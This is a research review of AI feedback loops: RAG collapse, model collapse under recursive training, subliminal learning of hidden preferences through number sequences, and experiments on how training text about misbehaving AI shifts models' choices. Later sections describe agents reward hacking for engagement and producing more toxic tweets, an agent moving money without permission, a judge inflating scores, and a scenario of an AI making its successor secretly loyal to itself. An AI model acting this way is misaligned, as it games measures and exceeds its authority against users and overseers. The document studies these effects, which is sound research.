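Rankers that match words behave differently. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that, in earlier tests, their preference between human-written and AI-written text varied. This is consistent with the suspicion that, when BM25 did the ranking in the NAVER experiment, the articles rose more because of their keywords than because a machine wrote them.

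Retrievers that Xion and Nejdl trained on machine-written passages developed a pronounced preference for machine-written text. If a search company trains each new ranker on pages that did well under the last one, and a rising share of those pages is machine-written, the bias could grow with each generation. This is conjecture, and developers could counteract the bias. Huang and colleagues reduced it by choosing training examples in which relevant and irrelevant passages were equally fluent, and by subtracting the component responsible for the bias from the embeddings of a finished retriever. All of these tests used openly available retrievers, so the size of any source bias in Google's or ChatGPT's search remains unknown.

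### RAG collapse

In Druck and Smith's Twitch simulation, a model's answers converged after it retrieved its own articles. They call this RAG collapse.

Every simulation starts from real web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. In each round the model answers ten times and then expands one or more of its answers into articles, under instructions not to change the answer. The three versions differ in what happens to the articles:

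- In Replace All, ten new articles take the place of everything the model read before. This runs for ten rounds.
- In Replace One, the version behind the Twitch example, a single article takes the place of one original page per round, so the last original disappears by round ten. This runs for 20 rounds.
- In Search, one article per round joins the originals in a pool, and a search tool picks the ten most relevant passages. This runs for up to 30 rounds.

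Search is the most realistic version, because an article has to win its place against the original pages.

Druck and Smith define collapse differently for two types of question. When a question asks for a comparison of named things, such as restaurants or streamers, the answers have collapsed if all ten name exactly the same ones. For other open questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, the answers have collapsed if GPT-5.2 checks ten pairs of them and judges every pair to be paraphrases. Druck and Smith left out questions with a single correct answer. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* points out that people want the same answer to those questions every time.

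By this definition, 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. Based on the published percentages, about 126 of the 1,528 (8%) met the definition in the first round, before the model had read anything it had written.

| Simulation and model | Comparison questions, first round → last round | Other open questions, first round → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
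| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 (larger experiment) | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

The Twitch question shows how this happens. In the first round, Kai Cenat appeared in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. The article for the next round comes from just one of those answers, so chance decides whether it names xQc. If it does, the next ten answers draw on one more page that names him, and more of them will probably include him, which makes the following article more likely to name him too. In this run, xQc ended up in every answer, while Ninja, a frequent choice at the start, no longer appeared in any.

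Druck and Smith compare the process to rolling a die. In ten rolls, there is a 16% chance of never seeing a 2. If that happens and you reweight the die to match your rolls, it will never show a 2 again. The drift in retrieval is similar, but the loss is a little less permanent because an original page or the model's training can bring a name back.

The surviving answer is therefore not a consensus of the original pages. When the researchers ran the Twitch question nine times, different streamers remained each time. Even among names that appeared in all ten first-round answers, 7–10% had dropped out by the end, including the game *Half-Life* on a question about the best video games of all time.

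A single article written by the model can be enough to cause collapse. In Replace One, 22.8% of the comparison questions had collapsed by the second round, when the model had read one of its own articles among five to ten pages. In Replace All, where it read only its own articles, the figure was 28.7%. Questions whose first answers were long and named many different things were less prone to collapse, although the correlations were modest (−0.25 for length and −0.34 for the number of things named).

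As a control, Druck and Smith ran the procedure without adding any articles written by the model itself. The answers did not collapse and varied only as much as expected from random sampling, so repeated asking is not the cause of the collapse. But any new article that answers the question directly might have the same effect, whether a person, another model or the same model wrote it. Druck and Smith did not run a control with articles by someone else, which would have tested this.

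A smaller worry is that, to save money, the researchers stopped any of the larger experiment's 844 simulations once all sampled pairs of answers had been paraphrases for four rounds in a row. Answers in some of the stopped simulations might have become more varied again. The smaller Search experiments had no such rule and produced similar rates, so the rule probably made little difference.

### Why a model cites its own articles

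Replace One shouldn't collapse nearly as fast as Replace All if a model gives each page equal weight. To find out why it does, Druck and Smith looked at the second round, in which one self-authored article competes with the original pages, and compared how often the model cited each kind of page:

| Kind of page | Citation rate |
|---|---|
| Self-authored | 38.9% |
| Original, machine-written | 9.4% |
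| Original, human-written | 7.4% |

A commercial detector, GPTZero, sorted the original pages into machine-written and human-written. Machine authorship alone made little difference. Consistent with this, the detector classified about 40% of the original pages for these comparison questions as machine-written, yet only about 3% of the questions had collapsed at the start.

Differences in measured quality do not fully explain why the model cited self-authored articles more often. GPT-5.2 scored every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and the self-authored articles scored higher on most of them, above all on giving a direct answer. Among the 193 pages with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited self-authored pages at a rate of 38.2%, against 13.3% for the originals. In a linear regression that held all eight scores fixed, self-authorship added 26 percentage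 points to the citation rate (95% confidence interval 23 to 29), while being machine-written did not raise the rate for originals.

The raw gap between self-authored and human-written pages was 31.5 points, so the measured qualities explain only about a sixth of it. The remaining gap could understate the preference. Panickssery and others found in 2024 that language models acting as judges favour their own text. If GPT-5.2 did so when it scored these pages, the regression counted part of the preference as quality.

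Still, the regression can't show whether the model cites its article because the content agrees with the answer it would have given anyway or because the article is in its own style. If style is the cause, a publisher could weaken the loop by having a person or another model rewrite the text. Rewriting won't help if the cause is agreement, and neither will a detector of machine-written text, because a human-written article that takes its list from ChatGPT would have the same effect.

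Druck and Smith suggest two follow-up tests that together could settle much of this. The first is to add an article that gives a different answer. If the same model writes it, the style stays the same but the agreement disappears. The second is to check whether a model over-cites another model's articles. If another model rewrites an article without changing the answer, the agreement remains but the original style is lost.

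Neither test would fully rule out a third explanation. A self-authored article combines what the model found on all the other pages, so it will support almost any sentence in a new answer, while each original page supports only a few. A model that chose its citations impartially would therefore still cite the article often. The thoroughness score captures some of this overlap, but probably not all of it.

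The ranking step seems to add to the problem. In the Search version, the search tool retrieved self-authored articles more often than their share of the pool would predict. Splitting pages into smaller passages before the search reduced collapse, which suggests that an article's influence comes partly from giving a complete answer in one place.

### How close the simulations come to real search

The simulations leave out several things that might slow a real loop. To avoid bias, the researchers hid each page's address from the model and labelled the pages "context 1", "context 2" and so on, which made Wikipedia and an anonymous blog look equally trustworthy. Real assistants can take a site's reputation into account, and a good reputation could protect the originals.

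No new human writing enters the simulations either. By the end of a Search run, up to about 30 articles by one model on one question compete with a fixed set of originals. On the real web, people would keep publishing about Twitch streamers, and the streamers would keep gaining and losing viewers. New material works against convergence, but the simulations can't show how much would be needed to prevent it. In the simulations, somebody also publishes an article based on the model's answer in every round, which is much more likely in reality for a question about the best running shoes than for one about a rare plant.

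Other gaps in Druck and Smith's study could mean that it overstates or understates the problem. They did not test agentic search, in which the model chooses its own queries and decides which results to read. A model that collects 70 candidate pages, as ChatGPT's slower setting did in Jiang and colleagues' study, might reduce the influence of any single article, or it might search for pages that confirm its first guess. Druck and Smith also did not test whether one model over-cites another's articles, or try instructions designed to prevent collapse, although asking for a range of views would be obvious and easy to try.

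Druck and Smith also have a commercial interest as executives at Graphite, which advises companies on how to become more visible in AI search. The paper has not been peer reviewed, as Axios notes. The version of *AI Search Collapse* on Graphite's website lists Adobe and Upwork among the firm's clients and says that Smith, its founder, teaches SEO. The firm stands to gain if marketers come to believe that a single well-placed article can determine what an assistant recommends. However, Druck and Smith published their raw data, described choices they rejected that would have produced faster collapse, and stated that they have not proved that RAG collapse is already happening. Their commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent replication, but a weaker reason to doubt the basic mechanism, which follows from fairly ordinary facts about random sampling and heavy citation.

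When Axios asked for comment, OpenAI said that it was "constantly refining" its search index, ranking and model behaviour, and Anthropic said that it was always improving its methods. Neither company said whether it checks for pages that its own models wrote. The companies are better placed to check than anyone else because they could compare retrieved pages with their models' past answers.

### Several models sharing one database

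On the web, a model reads articles by other models as well as its own. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this with three small models: Llama 3.1 from Meta, a chat model from DeepSeek, and one from Mistral. The models shared a database that began with 20 human-written posts about cryptocurrencies (seven positive, seven neutral and six negative). In each of 60 rounds, each model read a random half of the database, wrote 40 separate sentences about the future of Bitcoin, and added one of them to the database.

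After *t* rounds, the machine-written share of such a database is 3*t*/(20 + 3*t*), which passes one half in the seventh round and reaches 90% in the sixtieth.

Wang and colleagues measured convergence by converting the answers into embeddings, averaging them for each model, and calculating the distance between each pair of models. Their combined measure fell from about 20 to about 5. If the three models were equally far apart, each pair moved from about 8 units apart to about 2. At first, Llama predicted a stable price around $30,000, and DeepSeek's model wrote about PayPal and Tesla. By the end, all three produced nearly the same sentence about mainstream adoption, institutional integration, regulatory decisions and market volatility. Each model's 40 answers had also become much more alike.

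Each model read a random selection of posts from the database, with no ranking step. Convergence in this experiment therefore did not require source bias or a search tool that favours pages the model wrote. It is unknown whether the models gave extra weight to their own sentences once they had read them.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because each model always read half of a growing database, so it read ten posts at the start and about 100 at the end. Three people who each read 100 posts about Bitcoin would probably also write more similar summaries than three who each read ten. A control in which the database grew with new human-written posts would show how much of the convergence comes from the loop. The published results also cover only one question, and the models were small even for 2025.

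A mathematical version of the system adds some insight. Wang and colleagues replace each language model with a mixture of bell curves whose positions are fixed and whose weights change as it reads. In each round, every mixture moves towards the same average of everything posted so far. If it reads *k* points and moves by a fraction 1/*k* for each of them, the expected difference between any two mixtures shrinks by

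(1 − 1/k)^k ≈ 0.37

when *k* is large. At that rate less than 1% of the difference is left after five rounds. Their simulations converge far more slowly, and one was still dropping sharply around round 160. Random sampling keeps pushing the mixtures apart again, and the expected difference doesn't capture this, because positive and negative differences cancel out. For the same reason, the step in their proof sketch from an expected difference of zero to no difference at all does not follow. The calculation explains why the models are drawn together but is a poor guide to how fast.

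Wang and colleagues regard convergence as neither good nor bad in itself. Their final sentences about Bitcoin mention both growth and risks, which is arguably more balanced than a price prediction alone. But the system loses the variety that would let someone notice if the shared answer were wrong.

### Search, chatbots and republished answers

*Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how answers to a new question spread. It includes people who check an answer before they pass it on, whom the simulations so far leave out. The model has five parts: outside experts, the web, a search engine, a training set and a chatbot. Answers move between them as coloured tokens, with red for a bad answer (quality 0.1) and green and blue for good ones (0.4 and 0.5). Experts introduce all three equally often. People then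 take answers from the search engine or the chatbot and publish some of them on the web, where the search engine finds them again. The chatbot draws on both its training and the search engine, so there are several loops.

A single number, *C*, represents how carefully users check answers, with higher values meaning less care. An answer of quality *q* passes this check with a probability proportional to *q* + *C*. When *C* is 0.1, the red answer passes 15% of the time and the better, blue answer 46%, a ratio of three to one in favour of blue. When *C* is 1, which represents careless users, the red answer passes 27.5% of the time and the blue answer 37.5%, and the ratio falls to less than 1.4 to one.

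This filter acts on every pass through the loop. Three passes through careful people favour blue over red by 27 to one, while three passes through careless people favour it by only about 2.5 to one. A loop that includes attentive people can therefore remove errors, which the simulations without people could not show.

Garetto and colleagues compared three scenarios. The first had no chatbots. In the second, people republished ten search engine answers for each chatbot answer and checked both carefully. In the third, the proportions were reversed and people checked the chatbot's answers carelessly. Bad answers made up a smaller share of republished answers in the second scenario than in the first, presumably because the extra loop added another round of filtering. In the third, their share was about ten times higher than in the other two. When the chatbot also blended pairs of answers into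 new ones, that share roughly doubled.

Careless checking alone can't explain the tenfold increase, because the third scenario also doubles the fraction of chatbot answers that people reuse and adds material to the training set ten times faster. The authors warn that the results mean nothing in absolute terms, since nobody can measure most of the quantities that went into the model. In both scenarios with a chatbot, 60–70% of what the chatbot had absorbed about the topic had at some point passed through one of its own answers, but this figure too only illustrates what the assumptions imply and is not an estimate for any real system.

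Chance matters most in the first weeks, when few answers exist and a bad one can take an early lead. In the model, such a lead was much less likely when the chatbot declined to answer until more material had accumulated, but more questions went unanswered.

Garetto and colleagues examined 11.6 million questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions and vote on the answers, to see how long good answers take to emerge. Half of the answers that eventually ranked first appeared within 77 minutes of the question, but for 10% of the questions, the best answer took more than a year to reach first place. By comparison, search assistants repeated the content of Ray's and Germain's planted pages within a day.

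## Models trained on other models' text

A page in the training data changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The page can therefore influence answers on unrelated subjects for as long as the model lasts, whereas a page that a search assistant retrieves affects only one answer. Feedback through training is slow, and outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who trained chains of small models, each on text generated by the one before.

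### Nine generations of a small model

The best-known chain is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They fine-tuned (trained further) OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on a set of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations made up a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it write its own continuations, and repeated the process.

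One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. Generation 0, which had trained on the real articles, continued in fluent prose about Revival architecture but dated one church to both the 18th and late 19th centuries. Generation 1 mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 produced a list of languages, and generation 9 a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

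The average results are less dramatic. The model's perplexity (lower is better) on real Wikipedia text was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Training on generated text made the models worse, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". It's unclear whether this means a rise from 20 to 28 or an increase of 20 to 28 points, but either way the later models still predicted the articles far better than the original model had.

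In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the real articles, and performance fell only slightly. These models made ten passes through their data, compared with five for the others, so the real text may not fully explain the result.

Shumailov and colleagues named this process model collapse and divided it into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the distribution, which are the rare things in the data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety. In their experiments, later models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also a growing amount of strange text that the first model would hardly ever have produced.

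They attribute collapse to three kinds of error that compound over the generations:

- Sampling error comes from the limited size of a dataset, which can miss rare things by chance. It disappears as the dataset grows without limit.
- Fitting error arises when a model can't represent the shape of the data. Someone who fits a single bell curve to two separate clusters, for example, will get a curve that peaks in the empty space between them.
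- Learning error comes from the training procedure, which can miss the best model even with unlimited data.

Sampling error alone can cause collapse. In Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs*, the AI researcher Leqi Liu gives the example of a model that describes furry cats very well but forgets hairless ones. If 1% of texts about cats mention hairless ones, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing none, and a model that only reproduces its data would never mention them again. Over many generations, a topic with a 1% share has a 99% chance of vanishing and a 1% chance of becoming the only topic left. Druck and Smith's search simulations drifted in much the same way without any retraining.

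### The simplest case, a bell curve

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a normal distribution. The first step is to draw 100 samples from one with mean μ and variance σ², and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average x̄, and the fitted variance is the samples' average squared distance from x̄. The process then repeats, each time with 100 new samples from the latest fitted distribution.

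The fitted variance tends to come out slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. For *n* samples,

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

The left side averages nσ². The last term averages σ², since x̄ has a variance of σ²/n. The middle term therefore averages (n − 1)σ², and dividing it by *n* gives the expected fitted variance:

(1 − 1/n)σ² = 0.99σ² when n = 100

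Each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, so after 100 rounds it is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 10,000 samples per round, it would still be 99% after 100 rounds.

A typical run does worse than this average. A few lucky runs keep most of their variance and pull the average up, while half of all runs end below about 13%. (The logarithm of the variance falls by about 0.02 per round on average, and e⁻² is roughly 0.13.)

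Dividing by *n* − 1 corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. It shrinks towards zero in nearly every run, but in a few increasingly rare runs it grows large enough to keep the average constant.

The mean also drifts. The first refit moves it by about a tenth of a standard deviation in a random direction, and later refits do not tend to move it back. With the corrected estimator, its average squared displacement after 100 rounds equals the original variance. Over a chain of models, the distribution can therefore both narrow and shift away from its original centre.

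### Adding to the real data instead of replacing it

In the bell-curve example and the first version of the Wikipedia experiment, each generation's output replaces all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the output is added to the earlier data instead. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error in predicting real stories rose with every model size and setting they tried, and the eighth generation of the largest model wrote non-words such as "possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell.

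Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the result, so the researchers ran a third version. Each new dataset was fully synthetic and replaced the last, but it grew to match the size of the accumulated one. Performance still declined, but more slowly. They also found that error rose faster when the models sampled more conservatively. This suggests that the chain in the Wikipedia experiment collapsed faster than it would have with ordinary sampling, because its models generated text by searching for the most probable continuation.

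GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories used as real data in this experiment. The comparison between replacing and accumulating data is still fair, but it provides little evidence about whether models lose the peculiarities of human writing.

The image results were also weaker than the paper's general conclusion suggests. In models that generate faces, error kept rising under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement, and the faces seemed to lose details such as glasses.

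Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. A model predicts a number from *d* inputs, each generation contributes *T* data points, and random noise with variance σ² affects every point. Earlier work had found that under replacement, the expected test error after *n* generations is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Under accumulation it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

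The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When generation *i* joins the pool, it makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise moves the fit 1/*i* as far. Squaring the error turns this into 1/*i*², and these terms shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite. If each generation instead replaces the old data with a larger synthetic set, the terms are 1/*i*, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

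| Generation | Synthetic data replace the old | Larger synthetic sets replace the old | Synthetic data join the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Expected test error as a multiple of the first model's.*

The bell curve behaves the same way. If the 100 real samples stay in the pool and each round adds 100 more, round *t* multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100*t*²). The expected variance never falls below about 98.4% of the original, whereas replacing the samples each round reduces it to 37% after 100 rounds.

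Even when the error stays bounded and the model doesn't collapse, training on synthetic data can be much worse than training on the same amount of real data. In the regression example, ten generations' worth of real data would have cut the error to about a tenth of its starting value. One generation of real data and nine of synthetic data leave it at 1.55 times its starting value.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) uses this second type of comparison, replacing real data with synthetic data while keeping the total fixed. It concludes that the harm persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The work also finds that the harm is generally greater for larger models once the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. These findings don't contradict Gerstgrasser and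 colleagues, who asked whether error grows without limit, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent model collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs cases that violate those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. These cases are artificial, but they rule out any general guarantee that accumulating data is safe.

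### Which assumption fits real training?

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require error to grow without limit, variety to fall to zero, or rare data to disappear. In one experiment with generated faces, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the graph of these results as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

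The Wikipedia experiment has the same ambiguity. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of the paper, error rose at first and then settled at 12.5–50% above the first model's. This counts as collapse if the word means that models start to produce text with no basis in the original data, but not if it means runaway error.

They also note that the theorem about normal distributions mixes two effects. The distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean wanders, and the loss of variance has little to do with it. (Their derivation has the variance's contribution to the distance going to zero. It should level off at twice the original variance, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

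Their main argument is that replacement is unrealistic because nobody deletes the existing web data after training a model. Meta trained the first version of Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion, and the leading companies already hold copies of the web from before chatbot text was widespread. They conclude that runaway error is unlikely, that models will lose some rare data, and that nobody knows how much or how quickly. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this conclusion isn't neutral, but readers can check most of the conditions it depends on.

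*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text, and that this share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach half in late 2029. This fits accumulation better than replacement. But developers train on only a selection of what accumulates, and a model that trains on a fixed-size sample from a growing pool sees less real text each time. Schaeffer and colleagues report that in experiments on this intermediate case, error seems to stabilise, though nobody had proved that it must.

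*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies how fast quality falls under repeated fitting. In several simple cases the decline is exponential, as with the bell curve. The rate depends heavily on the amount of data. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that in a simple model of repeated sampling, the number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy, a measure of variety. With a dataset as large as the public web, reaching a single outcome would take trillions of generations.

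But that figure is about the last stage of collapse, and rare content disappears much earlier. A topic that appears in ten documents can vanish within a few generations, however large the rest of the dataset is. *Position* (2026), an unrelated paper on communities with little data, argues that model collapse particularly threatens them because it removes the tails of the distribution. In Science News, Shumailov himself considers collapse unlikely to affect users of the big companies' products, since those companies watch for drift in their data. He is more worried about people who build models on a smaller scale. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

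Most of these results describe a single line of models, each trained on the previous one's output. As *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out, thousands of real models draw on shared collections of text and add to them. Some mistakes may cancel out if the models make different ones, but sharing would not help if they make the same mistakes because they trained on much the same text.

### Filtering generated text

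Developers usually discard the worst machine-generated text before training on the rest, often using another model as the judge. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect of this filtering when the judge is imperfect.

In one linear regression setup, a verifier has its own estimate of the true relationship and accepts a synthetic data point only if it falls close to that estimate's prediction. This can improve the model at first, because the filter removes noisy points and adds information the model lacks. But in the long run the model converges on the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up. If the verifier's estimate is wrong, the early gains level off and may reverse.

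Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 real images of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. With filtering, it ended up drawing sharp digits, comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the digits degenerated.

A good filter can prevent collapse, but the system then depends on how the filter rates text. A filter that rates confident prose slightly higher could push each generation of models further towards it. If several companies used the same model as their filter, their products might grow more alike, even if none had trained on the others' text. Using that same model to measure quality would hide the problem, because scores would rise as the products' text moved closer to what it rates highly.

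### Preferences hidden in number sequences

The damage described so far is higher error or less variety, but one model can also influence another without causing either. In 2025, Alex Cloud and others reported that a model could acquire another model's preference by training on number sequences that the other model generated and that contained no reference to the preference. They called this subliminal learning.

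Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on openly available models. It works as follows:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love, say, wolves. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers keep 10,000 examples.
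3. A "student" model trains on these examples. It never sees the instruction about wolves.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain "wolf".

Wolves appeared in 8.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. Mentions of wolves in the training data can't explain the increase, because a filter excluded any text that named an animal.

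The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same underlying model, before either acquires the trait. A short calculation suggests why. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + δ, where δ is small. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The dot product of this step with δ is the same multiple of |Jδ|², which can't be negative. Imitation therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the training examples are about. If the two models start from unrelated weights, δ isn't small and the argument fails.

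This helps explain the effect, but it doesn't predict which preferences will transfer. It also applies only loosely to the wolf experiment, in which teacher and student had identical weights and the preference came from an instruction. For it to hold there, the instruction would have to act like a small change in the weights.

In practice, Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained students with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The correction's "rank" limits how complicated it can be. The share of wolf answers was 20.8% at rank 8, peaked at 50.4% at rank 32, and fell to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Some animals, such as dolphins, never transferred, and another model, Llama 3.1, showed no effect.

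The preference also depended on a line of text unrelated to animals. Qwen normally receives a system prompt, a standing instruction, saying it is Qwen and was created by Alibaba Cloud. Students trained with this line chose wolves far less often when tested without it, at most 13.1% of the time. Students trained and tested with a line calling them ChatGPT chose wolves in up to 97.9% of their answers. When the researchers applied the learned correction only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect returned for the animals they tested.

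The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent effects in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those results have the same explanation. Nief and colleagues do show that failing to find the effect under one set of conditions is weak evidence about other conditions. For example, someone who tested the student models without the system prompt would have concluded that nothing had happened.

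For feedback loops, the shared starting point matters most. A new model trained from scratch on web pages by many different models is unlikely to be affected. Fine-tuning one version of a model on another version's answers is much closer to the experiment, especially if both versions have the same system prompt. A closed loop would also form most easily in this case, since the student could serve as the next teacher.

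### Stories about misbehaving AI

A dataset can also influence a model through its explicit content. The web contains a lot of writing, from science fiction to safety research, about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. If models learn from this writing how an AI is supposed to behave, the warnings could help cause the behavior they describe, which would make them performative predictions.

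Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, which discarded 9.3% of the main training data. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

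The researchers then asked each model questions that described a scenario and offered two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions, and another 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
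|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus about 1% on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad examples do harm is rather weak. With roughly two million tokens of synthetic text for each covered question, misaligned choices rose by only six percentage points, to about 50%, and they didn't rise at all on the other questions. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI has an effect, though its filter removed neutral and positive discussion as well as negative.

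Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to questions without matching documents. This may be partly because the documents explained why the AI had rejected the tempting alternative. The filtered model had rarely read about such choices.

Companies train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe, and this training changed the results. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. However, other models that were given documents about badly behaved AI only late in their training remained worse after the same further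 training.

The researchers used small models, trained each version only once, and tested choices between two written options, which is very different from acting. Still, machine-written text that made up only 1% of a model's training data substantially changed its choices. The experiment tested only this one-way influence. In a feedback loop, a model's behaviour would also have to generate coverage that changes how its successors behave.

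### What inspecting a dataset can reveal

Reading a dataset works well for finding what is plainly in it, but missing material is harder to notice. A reviewer would notice the jackrabbits, and a word filter can find most discussion of AI. But suppose one document in a million used to mention some rare disease. A reviewer who reads 100,000 documents has about a 90% chance of finding no mention of it even if nothing has been lost. To be 95% sure of finding at least one mention, the reviewer would need to read about three million documents and know to look for that disease. Comparing the data with an older copy helps, if somebody kept one.

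Subliminal signals may be detectable even though readers can't see them. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much a hidden trait raised or lowered a model's probability of producing each token. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference in sequences from a model that preferred owls, and 71% in sequences from a model that gave malicious responses. The signal is therefore concentrated enough to look for, but the method requires access to a suitable model and a guess about which trait to test, neither of which a dataset of unknown origin provides.

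The content of a text does not reliably predict its effect either. One of the models trained on more stories about badly behaved AI behaved better than the ordinary model after its full training, so removing every such story may not make a model safer. The direct way to measure a text's effect is to train one model with it and one without it, then compare their behaviour under the conditions in which people will use them. Each such model took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones. Watermarks that survive training may show, with less computing, that a model learned from a particular source, but they don't show what it learned.

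## Agents that read and answer one another

An agent that posts something, reads the reactions and posts again is in a small feedback loop, even if nobody retrains it and every reaction comes from people.

### Rewriting a post to get a reaction

In 2024 Alexander Pan and others described such a loop in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. It is "in-context" when the model's weights stay the same and only its input text changes. Their agent rewrote tweets over several rounds to win more engagement from simulated users. Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) report in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that the tweets became more toxic as the agent did this.

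*LCO* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the problem and tests a way to reduce it. In output refinement, the agent revises a text after seeing how people reacted to the last version. In policy refinement, it revises its plan of action based on the results its tools return. For example, an agent whose payment fails for lack of funds might move money out of another account without asking. The harm can then include financial loss or leaked private data, as well as rude language.

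A test of one exchange will miss both, because the agent makes its first attempt before it receives any reaction. In their own experiment, Jane Pan and her colleagues showed that the first round can look healthy. They took 23 personal essays from college applications and had one model play two parts: a judge that scored each essay and suggested improvements, and an author that rewrote it. After five rewrites, human annotators scored all the versions using the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same run.

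With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rewrites, the judge's scores rose well above those of the annotators, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. A copy of the judge that had not seen the earlier rounds gave scores close to the annotators'. The inflation therefore came from the judge's part in the exchange, not from a general preference for machine-written essays.

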